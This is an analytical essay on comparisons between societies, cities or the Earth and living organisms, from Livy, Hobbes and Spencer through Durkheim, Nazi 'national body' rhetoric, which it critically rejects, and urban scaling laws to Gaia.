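### The belly and the artificial man

One of the oldest examples defends a ruling class. In 494 BC, by the traditional date, Roman commoners angry about debt left the city and camped outside it. Livy's *Ab urbe condita* relates that the senate sent Menenius Agrippa, a good speaker of plebeian origin, who told them a fable. In it, the other parts of the body resent working to feed the belly, which does nothing but enjoy what they bring. In Plutarch's version, the belly laughs at them because it takes in the body's nourishment only to send it back out to them.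 Menenius concluded that the senate does the same for the citizens.

The argument in the fable of the belly works only if the belly returns the food to the limbs. The commoners complained that creditors took their property and sometimes their freedom, and the fable assumes this complaint away. In Livy's account, they came back to Rome after winning tribunes, their own officials, who could protect them against the magistrates. The settlement therefore depended on something missing from the fable, because a body has no organ that defends the limbs against the belly.

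Thomas Hobbes used the image to defend strong government. His *Leviathan* (1651), written around the end of the English civil wars, describes the state as "an artificial man". Sovereignty is its soul, magistrates are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death. People create this body when each agrees with all the others to accept one sovereign's decisions as their own. Hobbes's case for obedience rests on that agreement and on the misery of living without it, so it does not depend on comparing the state to a body. Hobbes also held that the agreement leaves each man the right, which no limb has, to resist those who come to kill him, even if the sovereign has lawfully condemned him.

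Spencer later complained that Hobbes had treated society as an organism in its nature but a machine in its origin. Hobbes would probably have seen no contradiction, because he thought living bodies were machines too, with the heart as a spring.

### Spencer's social organism

Spencer argued in *The Social Organism* (1860) that societies grow and are not made. No ruler had ordered Lancashire to spin cotton or Sheffield to make cutlery. The division of labour had developed over generations as people, mostly unaware of it, pursued their own wants.

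Spencer listed four ways in which societies resemble organisms. Both start small and grow, and both become more complex as they do so. Their parts come to depend on one another until none can live without the rest. The whole also outlives its parts, which die and are replaced. He claimed that only organisms and societies have these features. He then listed four differences and tried to minimize each one.

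| Difference | Spencer's qualification |
|---|---|
| Societies have no definite outer form | Neither do many plants and simple animals |
| Their living parts do not form a continuous mass | Some simple organisms consist of cells scattered through jelly, and plants and animals fill the space between people |
| Their parts can move about | People mostly work in fixed places, and others take over when they leave |
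| All their members can feel, whereas in an animal only one tissue can | In the simplest animals, whatever sensitivity exists belongs to every part |

Spencer thought the fourth difference was perhaps the most important. He argued that the other parts of an animal rightly serve its nervous system, because all the animal's pleasure and pain occur there. A society has no consciousness of its own, and its members cannot lose theirs. The state therefore exists "solely for the benefit of citizens", and nobody may sacrifice the citizens' welfare to a supposed benefit of the whole.

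This is the best argument in the essay, and it rests on a difference between societies and organisms. Spencer asserted without argument that societies have no experiences, but his conclusion doesn't depend heavily on that claim. If a society did feel something, its members would still feel too, and their welfare would still count. He weakened the argument more by adding, without evidence, that labouring people feel less than educated people, because anyone who believed that could discount the welfare of the poor.

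The likenesses explain less. Spencer matched traders to blood vessels and double-track railways to arteries and veins. Telegraph wires run beside railways because the route is already cleared, but Spencer was struck by the resemblance to nerves running beside arteries. He also compared Parliament to the higher brain, since a good Parliament balances the interests of the classes much as a good brain balances a person's various interests. That comparison caused him trouble, because he wanted a government that did very little.

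### Huxley's objection and Spencer's reply

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley was Spencer's friend and a supporter of England's new public schools. Opponents of the schools held that the state should only prevent aggression and enforce contracts. In *Administrative Nihilism* (1871), Huxley quoted Spencer's comparison of the brain to Parliament and asked what would become of a body run on the opponents' principles. He imagined each muscle denying that the nervous system had any right to interfere with it, except to stop it from hindering another muscle. In a real body, Huxley wrote, the brain rules the parts "with a rod of iron", and questioning its authority means paralysis or death. He concluded that the analogy, if it counted for anything, supported far more government than England had or than he wanted.

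Huxley then chose not to base his own argument on the analogy between society and a body. He argued that every society depends on an express or implied contract in which members give up some freedom to gain the advantages of living together, whereas no higher organism develops from once-independent beings joining together. He preferred to compare society to a molecule, whose atoms keep their own powers and can break away.

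Huxley was right about how an embryo develops, though not about how complex cells evolved, as the case of mitochondria shows. His idea of a contract is a bigger problem, because he counted a slave who works to avoid a flogging as a party to one. If that is a contract, we can't tell whether a society's members benefit from it or are merely afraid just by knowing that it rests on contract.

Spencer replied in December 1871 in the essay "Specialized Administration". He pointed out that a vertebrate has two sets of organs under different kinds of control. The muscles and senses deal with a changing world, so they need a centre that can direct them from moment to moment. The gut, heart and glands do much the same work every day and largely run themselves. Digestion continues during sleep, and a cold-blooded animal's heart keeps beating for some time after removal from the body.

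Spencer compared an army to the muscles and industry to the gut. He called control "positively regulative" when it directs what someone does, as when a government tells a farmer how to cultivate his land, and "negatively regulative" when it only restrains them, as when a government stops the farmer from taking his neighbour's crops. He thought industry needs only negative regulation, because producers already know from prices and orders what to make. Liverpool kept importing and Manchester kept manufacturing while ministers were away shooting grouse. Organs also compete for blood, and they grow if they receive more of it when they work harder. By enforcing contracts, the state similarly ensures that extra work brings extra pay.

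Some of this physiology still holds, since the heart has its own pacemaker and the gut has its own network of nerves. Spencer was wrong that the floating colonies related to the Portuguese man-of-war have no nervous system, although they do lack a brain. Huxley was not persuaded and later replied that he could hardly tell purely negative regulation from the "administrative nihilism" he had criticised.

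Elwick, in *Herbert Spencer and the Disunity of the Social Organism* (2003), traces the quarrel between Spencer and Huxley to their different ideas of what a body is. Spencer had learned his biology from animals such as the centipede, which has a small nerve centre in each segment and keeps walking after losing its head. Huxley had studied similar animals but refused to call their semi-independent parts individuals, and coined the word "zooid" for them. For more than a century, critics repeated Huxley's charge that Spencer had contradicted himself. Elwick argues that they did so because they took Huxley's definition of an organism for granted.

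If this is right, Spencer can escape the contradiction, but only at a price.

We can match industry with the gut rather than the muscles only if we already believe that industry runs well without direction, and the evidence for that has to come from industry. One of his inferences holds up better. He expected societies to loosen in peace and centralise in wartime, as the northern United States had done before and during the Civil War. That inference depends on the need for fast joint action against an enemy, which armies and muscles share.

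### Durkheim and Cannon

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim used the comparison more moderately in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). He argued that small, simple societies hold together because their members live and believe alike, which he called mechanical solidarity. In complex societies, where members differ more, he thought people hold together because they depend on one another's work, as organs do. He called this organic solidarity. As evidence he pointed to law, which he thought had shifted from punishing offences against shared beliefs towards repairing damage between people, as contract law does.

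Durkheim rejected Spencer's view that exchange between self-interested people could sustain a complex society. He argued that contracts work only under rules that the parties did not make, including rules about which contracts are binding. He also thought the comparison with organs fails because workers, unlike cells, can want a different job. When inherited wealth or class assigns people to work that does not suit them, the division of labour produces conflict instead of the solidarity it should produce.

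The American physiologist Walter Cannon drew nearly the opposite lesson from the organs that Spencer had used to defend free markets. Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the way a body keeps variables such as temperature within bounds through feedback. When blood sugar falls, the liver releases stored sugar, and when it rises too far, the kidneys excrete the excess. In the epilogue to *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), written during the Depression, he compared the blood to a nation's system of transport and trade. He thought that societies had only rudimentary means of keeping that system steady, and suggested that they might need some authority to manage stocks and production.

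Spencer and Cannon agreed that the body's interior regulates itself without conscious direction. Spencer assumed that markets already regulated themselves this way, but Cannon, writing when millions were out of work, concluded that they did not. The analogy can be a reason to look for feedback in an economy, but it can't show whether the feedback exists or who should supply it if it is missing.

### The national body and racial persecution

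In Nazi Germany, officials and doctors wrote of a *Volkskörper*, a national or racial body whose health the state had to protect. A law of July 1933 allowed special courts to order the sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary conditions, and doctors sterilised roughly 400,000 people under the regime. Propagandists called Jews parasites and bacilli. At Auschwitz, the prisoner doctor Ella Lingens-Reiner asked the SS doctor Fritz Klein how he reconciled the killing with his medical oath. Klein replied that he would cut a gangrenous appendix out of a diseased body, and that the Jews were such an appendix in the body of mankind. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton recorded the exchange in *The Nazi Doctors* (1986).

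Klein's answer rests on a lie about Jews, who were harming nobody. The argument would still be wrong without the lie, because people could apply it to anyone whose care costs the state money. The Nazi regime did this when it murdered tens of thousands of disabled and mentally ill patients. The argument wrongly assumes that people matter only as parts of a nation, a view the Nazis expressed in the slogan "You are nothing, your people is everything." A surgeon may remove an appendix for the patient's sake because the appendix has no welfare of its own, but a person does, whatever they contribute to the nation.

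Spencer's fourth difference rules out that inference. Elwick reports that the historian David Wiltshire nevertheless concluded in 1978 that Spencer's thought had helped to legitimise Fascism. Spencer's ranking of "lowest races" and his hostility to public relief did give later writers other material. But he had explicitly rejected the claim that citizens exist for the state, and he did so again in his reply to Huxley.

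People can describe a nation as a body without supporting persecution. Virchow, who had compared the body to a state of cells, was a liberal politician who opposed antisemitism. But some experiments suggest that the image can harden attitudes to immigrants. It is most dangerous when it presents a group of people as a disease, because this implies that the group should be eliminated.

### Human groups as superorganisms

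Biologists' renewed interest in superorganisms has given the comparison a modern scientific form. In a 2012 review, the psychologist Selin Kesebir identified five features of superorganisms that human groups partly share: ways of integrating members, ways of acting together, little heritable variation within the group, a common fate, and ways of settling conflicts in the group's favour.

Humans are good at integration. Language lets them share plans and knowledge, and even simple coordination can make them more cooperative. In 2009 Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath had small groups of students walk around a campus, some groups in step and others normally. The groups that had walked in step cooperated more in a later game.

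People also tend to conform, which helps a group act as one. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students to match the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about a third of the time, so most of their answers were still independent. When one actor gave the right answer, the students made only about a quarter as many errors.

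Human groups come off worst on heritable variation. Citizens lack the shared genes of a body's cells, so a defender of the analogy has to look to culture. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries using a measure called F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all variation that lies between groups:

F<sub>ST</sub> = variation between groups / total variation

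By one estimate, differences between neighbouring countries account for about 0.5% of the variation in genes and about 8% of the variation in answers to a survey of values. Neighbouring countries therefore differ much more in culture than in genes. But about 92% of the variation in values lies within countries, so the people of a country are much less alike in their values than the cells of a body are in their genes.

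A common fate can unite people quickly, especially under threat, but the unity may not last. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to 90% later that month. By the autumn of 2005 it was below 50%. People also have more ways than cells do to escape their group's fate, since they can emigrate or join the winning side.

Experiments with money show how groups can restrain selfish members. In a game that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2002, each of four players received 20 units and could keep them or invest them in a common project. Each invested unit paid 0.4 units to every player, so it returned 1.6 units to the group in total but left the investor 0.6 units worse off. If everyone invested everything, each player ended with 4 × 20 × 0.4 = 32 units. A player who invested nothing while the other three invested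 everything ended with 20 + 3 × 20 × 0.4 = 44 units.

Investment declined over repeated rounds. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, many punished those who had invested little, and investment rose. They punished even though the groups changed each round, so they could not expect to gain from it later. But punishment does not always serve the group. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities and found that in some of them players often punished those who had invested the most.

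Kesebir concluded that people have a partial and flexible capacity for all five features, and that identifying with a group activates this capacity and threats to the group strengthen it. This claim about what people can do under certain conditions fits the evidence better than calling human societies superorganisms outright.

In an essay for ProSocial World, David Sloan Wilson counts hunter-gatherer groups and the larger societies that followed among the evolutionary transitions that produced new organisms. Organisms need defences against invaders and cancers, so he treats a group's moral system as its immune system, which punishes cheats and expels foreign beliefs. He describes this response without always approving of it. When whistleblowers expose a group that harms the wider society, he notes, the group treats them "as if they were the cancer". Medical vocabulary therefore needs care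 even in science, because an immune response can protect a group that is in the wrong.

### Cultural group selection and its critics

The theory of cultural group selection offers an explanation for why human groups might have such features without close kinship. Groups differ in their norms and institutions, and norms that help a group survive, grow or attract imitators can spread at the expense of others. In a 2016 article, Richerson and colleagues argued that the evidence meets the theory's five requirements: people inherit culture, the inherited traits include cooperative norms, large groups differ enough for selection to act on them, these differences affect the outcome of competition between groups, and this process best explains some human traits.

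One of their standard cases is the nineteenth-century expansion of the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, at the expense of the neighbouring Dinka. Nuer customs of kinship and marriage payments apparently let them bring together larger fighting forces. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Richerson examined records from New Guinea and estimated that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each generation, depending on the region, though many of their members survived and joined other groups. At such rates, a useful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals. This is fast enough to matter over human prehistory but too slow to explain most of what modern states do, since governments rewrite laws within years.

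The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the wider idea of group selection in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. Genes spread by making many copies of themselves, but people call an empire successful because it is large or lasts a long time, not because it has left many daughter empires. Unlike random mutations, new institutions come largely from people who foresee their effects. Pinker thought calling this process selection added little to ordinary history. He also denied that people have the psychology of bees. Much sacrifice for the group comes from conscripts and others who have no choice, and much generosity improves the giver's reputation.

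Pinker's first objection is strong against the claim that a nation is a unit of selection, since nations seldom reproduce in any clear sense. It is weaker against the claim that norms spread because of their effects on groups, which requires only that people inherit or copy the norms. His point about conscripts counts against an evolved willingness to die for strangers, but it also gives some support to the claim about norms, because conscription is an institution that can help one state defeat another and that other states can copy.

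In 2011, Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace ran economic games in 16 villages of one society, the Pahari Korwa of India, and found that cooperation varied about as much between the villages as earlier studies had found it did between societies. Those studies had treated the variation between societies as evidence of cultural differences. Local conditions, such as village size, partly explained the variation between villages. Cultural group selection may still have shaped human cooperation, but differences between societies in such games are poor evidence for it unless researchers also compare communities within each society.

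Even if the theory is right, it does not follow that societies are organisms. A norm can spread because it helps a group win wars, even though it makes most of the group's members miserable.

### Four questions about a nation state

A nation state shares several mechanisms with a body, which support different inferences. Its specialised producers depend on one another, so a fuel shortage can disable industries that have little else in common, much as the failure of one organ can disable others. It also has feedback mechanisms, such as unemployment insurance, which pays out more when people lose their jobs. We can't infer from either similarity how much authority a government should have.

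Citizens cooperate because of pay, law, habit, attachment to the nation and sometimes fear. These tie them together less closely than the cells of a body, which depend on the same body to pass on their genes. A citizen's children may do well after the state collapses, and a citizen who leaves can live under another state. Cooperation may therefore weaken when wages stop, courts lose people's trust or the government can no longer enforce its orders.

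Even a peaceful state has a good deal of internal conflict, so in Queller and Strassmann's terms it is a society rather than an organism. It may become more like an organism during an invasion and less like one in a civil war. Courts, police and elections limit much of this conflict, but the people who control them can also use them against everyone else. Worker bees police one another's eggs, but no small group of them controls the policing, so no such group can use it against the others.

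The state has a fairly good claim to be a group agent. It has official views and aims, procedures for revising them, and officials who act on them, and it can keep commitments for longer than a human life. In 2015 the British government repaid the last of a loan it had taken out to fight the First World War, when almost nobody from that time was still alive. That agency belongs to the state's institutions. The nation, meaning all its people, has millions of conflicting aims and no procedure of its own for reconciling them.

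## Cities as organisms and brains

Spencer compared railways to arteries based on little more than their appearance. Later comparisons between cities and bodies rest on measurements, and some can be made without deciding whether a city is alive or has aims.

In 1965 the American sanitary engineer Abel Wolman published "The Metabolism of Cities". An animal's metabolism is the chemistry that turns its food into energy, tissue and waste. Wolman applied the word to the materials a city needs to sustain its inhabitants at home, at work and at play, and to the waste they leave. He estimated both for a hypothetical American city of one million people. According to CityLab (2017), his estimate for waste was 120 gallons of sewage and four pounds of refuse per person per day. For the whole city, that comes to about 500,000 US tons of sewage and 2,000 tons of refuse a day.

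Researchers call this kind of accounting urban metabolism. It works because matter that enters a city must either leave or accumulate there. If pipes bring in 150 gallons of water per person each day and 120 leave as sewage, the other 30 must have leaked, evaporated or gone into gardens and products. The same reasoning applies to a farm or a warehouse, so it doesn't show that a city is an organism. An animal also regulates its intake, for instance through hunger, but a table of flows can't show whether a city does anything similar.

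### Scaling in animals and cities

In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's metabolic rate, the energy it uses per unit of time, is roughly proportional to its body mass raised to the power 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy.

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, looked for similar laws in cities. They used the equation

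Y = Y₀N^β

where *N* is a city's population, *Y* is a total such as wages or length of cable, *Y*₀ is a constant and β is the exponent. They found exponents below 1 for infrastructure, such as 0.77 for petrol stations and 0.87 for electrical cables. Exponents for individual needs such as housing were about 1. Many results of social life had exponents above 1, including wages (1.12), serious crime (1.16) and patents (1.27).

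| Quantity | β | Total when size doubles | Amount per kilogram or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal metabolism | 0.75 | × 1.68 | 16% less |
| Typical infrastructure | 0.85 | × 1.80 | 10% less |
| Housing | 1.00 | × 2.00 | Unchanged |
| Typical social output | 1.15 | × 2.22 | 11% more |

Bettencourt and West (2010), in *A unified theory of urban living*, compared cities' savings on infrastructure with those in organisms, anthills and beehives. They attributed the biological savings to the networks that sustain life, such as blood vessels. This half of the analogy is reasonable, because cities also supply many scattered users through branching pipes and cables.

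Exponents above 1 have no counterpart in animal metabolism. They would mean that each kilogram of an elephant used more energy than each kilogram of a mouse, when it actually uses much less. The elephant would also struggle to lose the heat, since an animal's surface grows more slowly than its volume. Wages, patents and crimes depend on contacts between people and do not measure energy use. In a larger city, workers have more possible employers, inventors have more possible collaborators and criminals have more possible victims, whereas a liver cell does not gain in the same way from living in a larger body.

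### The growth equation

Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining its inhabitants and adding new ones. If maintaining each inhabitant costs *R* and adding one costs *E*, population grows as

d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*

When β is below 1, maintenance eventually uses all of a city's resources and the city stops growing, much as an animal does when it reaches adulthood. When β is 1, growth is exponential. When β is above 1, a city that is large enough to grow at all has a percentage growth rate that rises as it gets larger.

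If we leave out maintenance, each doubling of the population takes 2^(1−β) times as long as the one before, or about 0.9 times as long when β = 1.15. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 18 and the one after that about 16. The times for infinitely many doublings add up to only about 200 years, so the population in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity.

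A real city would run out of resources before it reached the singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues suggested that major innovations can reset the equation and postpone the singularity, but the next singularity then arrives sooner, so innovations have to come faster and faster.

If cities share the same constants, the equation also implies that larger cities grow proportionally faster than smaller ones. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, compared city growth using satellite data covering the world from 1975 to 2025 and American census records from 1850 to 2020. Large cities grew fastest early in a country's urbanisation, but cities of all sizes later grew at similar rates. Much of a city's growth comes from migration, so even if migration hides the effect of size, an equation that leaves it out will predict a city's future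 poorly.

### Why larger cities might produce more per person

In 2013 Bettencourt proposed a mechanism that yields both kinds of exponent. He began with the assumption, as *Superlinear and sublinear urban scaling in geographical network model of the city* (2014) summarises it, that citizens explore the whole city to benefit from it and that the city develops so that they can. Leaving out constants, the argument has three steps:

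1. Crossing a city of area *A* costs a person an amount proportional to √*A*, and the benefit from the people met on the way is proportional to the density, *N*/*A*. If the benefit just covers the cost, √*A* ∝ *N*/*A*, so *A* ∝ *N*^(2/3).
2. Streets and pipes grow gradually, and each new person needs a stretch about as long as the typical gap between people, √(*A*/*N*) ∝ *N*^(−1/6). The total area of the network is then *A*ₙ ∝ *N* × *N*^(−1/6) = *N*^(5/6).
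3. People meet in this network, so the number of contacts per person is proportional to *N*/*A*ₙ. If social output is proportional to all contacts together, *Y* ∝ *N*²/*A*ₙ = *N*^(7/6).

Bettencourt also assumed that the effort a person can put into contacts does not grow with city size. The resulting exponents, about 0.83 for infrastructure and 1.17 for output, are close to typical measured values. On this account, larger cities have less infrastructure per person and more output per person for linked reasons, because people who share a smaller area of street meet more often.

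The model always produces pairs of exponents equally far above and below 1. *Superlinear and sublinear urban scaling* argues that it therefore can't describe the variety found in real cities. For example, an exponent of 1.27 for patents would require one of 0.73 for infrastructure. Other mechanisms give similar results. *How the geometry of cities explains urban scaling laws and determines their exponents* (Molinero and Thurner, 2019) derives both kinds of exponent from the fractal geometry of cities and tests this account on 4,750 European cities. A review cited in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) lists dozens of such models. A measured exponent near 7/6 is therefore only weak evidence for Bettencourt's mechanism.

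### Disputes over the exponents

In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2011) questioned whether cities follow much of a scaling law. He argued that the striking fits came largely from using city totals instead of amounts per person. New York would have more total income than a small town even if its residents were no richer, so total income will correlate with population almost regardless of how city size affects income per person.

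A calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a city's total wages scale with its population to the power of 1.12, the natural logarithm of population has a standard deviation of 1, and the logarithm of wages per person scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.25. Population then accounts for about 95% of the variation in the logarithm of total wages, but only about 19% of the variation in the logarithm of wages per person.

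Shalizi attributed the remaining link between size and productivity to specialist services, which produce a lot of value per worker and concentrate in large cities. *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) replied that explaining the link by industry is redundant, because a city's mix of industries itself depends on its size. Larger cities contain nearly all the industries of smaller ones, plus others. Bettencourt and colleagues had also argued, in *Urban Scaling and Its Deviations* (2010), that amounts per person mix the general effect of size with the peculiarities of each city.

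The reply works if a city's size attracts the specialist services. If a city instead has banks because it is a capital or a port, and grows because it has banks, industry explains the growth. A comparison of cities at one date can't distinguish these possibilities.

The exponents also depend on where a city ends. If researchers draw a boundary too tightly, they count what commuters produce but leave the commuters out of the population. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, used thresholds of population density and commuting to define the cities of England and Wales in thousands of ways. Most indicators rose in proportion to population under any definition. Barthelemy's *Tomography of scaling* (2019) points out that the exponents for the others varied considerably and could fall on either side of 1. It also notes that a straight line,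 with one fewer parameter, also fits the 2010 output of American metropolitan areas well.

Later studies gave the supporters some new evidence. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (2017) re-estimated the exponent for income from two censuses, using different territorial units, and reported a value above 1. *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes a European study by Bettencourt and José Lobo that used one definition of a city for several countries and found scaling easier to identify when it pooled them, which is plausible because most European countries have only a few large cities. Boundaries also affect the exponents for infrastructure. *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, a study of the contiguous United States, found that including sparsely populated fringes often moves exponents below 1 closer to 1.

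Even with agreed boundaries, the result depends on the statistical method. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms by least squares, which gives a town of 50,000 people as much influence as New York. A model that starts from individuals gives the largest cities more influence, because most people in the data may live there. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues compared several probabilistic models in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) and concluded that the estimate of β depends sensitively on which model is used.

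### Cities compared and cities growing

Bettencourt said in Scientific American's *If You Can Make it There…* that the scaling laws give some indication of how a city will behave as it grows. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) say in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* that the laws generally do not.

Suppose one city has a million people on 100 square kilometres and another has four million on 250. If each city keeps the same density as it grows, its area doubles when its population doubles. But comparing the two cities gives an exponent for area against population of ln 2.5 / ln 4, or about 0.66, from which a reader could wrongly conclude that a city becomes denser as it grows.

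The general result is a formula. Let *x* be the logarithm of a city's population, and let the city's own path at a given date be ln *Y* = *a* + *bx*, where *a* and *b* can differ between cities. The exponent from comparing the cities at that date is

β = mean(*b*) + Cov(*x*, *a*)/Var(*x*) + Cov(*x*, (*b* − mean(*b*))*x*)/Var(*x*)

Only the first term describes how the average city changes as it grows. The other two reflect differences between large and small cities and rarely cancel out.

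Marquis and Barthelemy found this in data on built-up area. The area of individual cities grew in proportion to their population, sometimes with a change of density partway through. But when they compared the 19 cities in one dataset at a single date, they got exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7.

They also examined wages in 363 American metropolitan areas. Comparing these areas in 2006 gave an exponent of 1.13, close to Bettencourt's predicted 7/6, and the exponent stayed stable from 1969 to 2015. But when they followed individual areas over time, the average exponent was between 4 and 5.

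The wage result is less damaging than it looks. Productivity and inflation raise pay over time, even in a city whose population hardly changes. If pay per person rises by 4% a year for these reasons and the population grows by 1%, the rise in pay alone adds about 4 to the city's exponent. Bettencourt and others made a similar point in 2020. The result for area is harder to dismiss, because inflation does not affect land area, but it comes from a small number of cities.

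Kleiber's law also comes from comparing different animals, so a comparison at one date can sometimes reveal a real constraint. Marquis and Barthelemy argue that this works for animals because large and small ones face similar problems in moving energy through their bodies. Cities differ much more in their histories, terrain and institutions. This difference is a disanalogy by Bartha's test, because predicting how a city will change as it grows depends on larger cities being scaled-up versions of smaller ones. Larger cities do tend to have higher pay in some countries, but it does not follow that adding people to a city will raise pay there.

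### Highways and the cortex

Mark Changizi and Marc Destefano of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute compared city highways with the neocortex, the outer sheet of a mammal's brain. They matched highways to the pyramidal neurons that carry signals across the cortex, and highway exits to synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals on. The number of highways or pyramidal neurons grew roughly as surface area to the power 3/4, and the number of exits or synapses as surface area to the power 9/8. Exits per highway and synapses per neuron therefore both grow with an exponent of about 3/8, the figure given in the university's announcement, *Ego City*. When the surface area doubles, each highway has about 30% more exits and each neuron about 30% more synapses.

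Changizi explained the match by saying that cities and brains both need to stay equally well connected as they grow. This explanation is reasonable, and it might help planners estimate how many exits a growing city's highways will need. But the study counted connections and did not measure what passes through them. Neurons combine incoming signals and fire when these are strong enough, but highway exits do nothing comparable with the cars that reach them. The comparison between swarms and brains was stronger because both have rival populations that inhibit each other until one option wins. Nobody has shown that highways make decisions this way, so their similarity to the cortex gives no reason to believe that a city has thoughts.

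### The slime mould and Tokyo's railways

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spreads across the forest floor as a single giant cell with many nuclei, connecting its food sources with a network of tubes. For *Rules for biologically-inspired adaptive network design* (2010), Tero, Takagi and colleagues placed food at 36 points representing cities around Tokyo and let the slime mould grow outwards from Tokyo. It filled much of the available space and then thinned out into a smaller number of thick tubes. Because *Physarum* avoids bright light, in some trials the researchers lit areas representing mountains and water.

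They compared the tubes with the region's real railways, using the shortest possible network that joins all the cities as a baseline.

| Measure | Railways | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|
| Total length (baseline = 1) | 1.8 | 1.75 ± 0.30 |
| Average travel distance between cities (baseline = 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Single breaks that would cut off part of the network | 4% | 20 ± 13%, or 14 ± 4% with lighting |

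The slime mould's networks matched the railways in total length and efficiency on average, though individual trials varied a good deal. Its networks were easier to break, which is surprising because natural selection should favour spare connections. This result also conflicts with *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould cognition that contrasts robust biological networks with human ones that favour short paths.

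Tero and colleagues also built a model of how the tubes adapt. Each tube has a conductivity *D*, which says how easily fluid passes through it, and carries a flow *Q* driven by differences in pressure. Its conductivity changes as

d*D*/d*t* = |*Q*|^γ / (1 + |*Q*|^γ) − *D*

Tubes with a lot of flow therefore widen, and tubes with little flow shrink. With γ = 1.8, a tube with a steady flow of 2 settles at a conductivity of about 0.78, and one with a flow of 0.2 settles at about 0.05, so ten times the flow produces about fifteen times the conductivity. As with the ants' scent trails, use strengthens a route. With suitable settings, the model's networks were better protected against breaks, relative to their length, than either the railways or the real slime mould.

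One of the researchers, Mark Fricker, told Science News that the slime mould has no central brain and no awareness of the overall problem. People planned the railways, yet the results were similar. A good network can therefore arise with or without foresight, so we can't infer from its quality that a mind designed it or that the network itself has a mind.

In *Model organism as boundary object*, Dębińska (2026) also points out that such experiments abstract from both systems. The same network structure can result from many different processes, so a match in structure explains little about how either network formed. The researchers also choose where to put the food, and nothing in the dish corresponds to landowners, elections or earlier railway lines. Dębińska argues that these experiments build in the assumption that human networks also operate in empty space. The computer scientist Andrew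 Adamatzky has used slime moulds to simulate migration across the US-Mexico border. In her view, such work makes migration and colonisation look like natural processes and hides the politics behind them.

The experiment supports a limited use of the analogy, because engineers can apply the tube rule to networks without central control, such as arrays of wireless sensors, and test whether it works.

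### Urban scaling and the fate of civilisations

*Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (Wong and Bartlett, 2022) extended urban scaling to whole civilisations, including alien ones, to try to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe that seems suited to life.

They suggest that communications technology could turn a planet into one virtual city that follows the same growth equation, with an exponent above 1. The civilisation would then approach one singularity after another and would need an innovation each time to avoid collapse. Eventually it would need innovations faster than it could produce them, which they call "asymptotic burnout". If it understood the danger in time, it could give up endless growth in favour of homeostasis, a change they call "homeostatic awakening". Civilisations that collapsed or stopped expanding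 would both be hard to detect.

Wong and Bartlett acknowledge that no evidence yet supports the hypothesis, and they list four assumptions behind it:

1. The growth equation of Bettencourt and colleagues is correct and applies beyond cities.
2. Social contacts produce the exponents above 1.
3. A civilisation connected online follows a similar equation, also with an exponent above 1.
4. The same reasoning holds for alien societies.

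Musso and colleagues' findings count against the first assumption, at least for cities in highly urbanised countries. The evidence on energy, which matters most for a crisis of resources, is also mixed. Wong and Bartlett state that a city's total energy use grows faster than its population. In the 2007 data, electricity use in German cities did grow faster than population (with an exponent of 1.07), but petrol sales in American cities grew more slowly (0.79).

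The third assumption is probably the weakest. Bettencourt's derivation depends on the cost of crossing a city and the area of its streets, and neither limits contacts between people online. Researchers also estimate β by comparing many cities, but there is only one global civilisation. They would have to follow it over time, and changes in technology would be hard to separate from the effect of size.

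Extrapolating runaway growth has gone wrong before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth instead slowed from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to below 1%.

Wong and Bartlett also conclude that a civilisation with an exponent between 1 and 2 could in theory survive forever by innovating in time, whereas one with an exponent above 2 would face a fixed end. They take the time between resets to be proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1), where *N* is the population at the start of each cycle. If *N* grows by equal amounts from one cycle to the next, the times add up to infinity when β is below 2, as they claim. But if *N* doubles each cycle, the total is finite for any β above 1, so the conclusion also depends on how population grows between resets.

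The "awakening" adds a claim about agency. Wong and Bartlett call a city a "superagent" partly because it keeps its identity while its inhabitants come and go. But a river also keeps its identity while its water changes, and it has no aims. To give up growth deliberately, a civilisation would need a way to form a shared view of its situation and act on it. Their examples of smaller awakenings include the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and the moratorium on whaling. In both cases, governments negotiated limits and then had to enforce them at home. Those governments could act as group agents because they had procedures for making decisions, and an exponent above 1 doesn't provide such procedures.

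## The Earth as a self-regulating organism

Wong and Bartlett imagined a civilisation that chooses homeostasis over growth. Half a century earlier, the British chemist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis had proposed that life on Earth already maintains homeostasis without anyone choosing it. In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and Margulis (1974) suggested that all living things together can act "as a single entity" to regulate the chemistry of the air, the acidity of the Earth's surface and possibly the climate. They called this the Gaia hypothesis, after the Greek goddess of the Earth.

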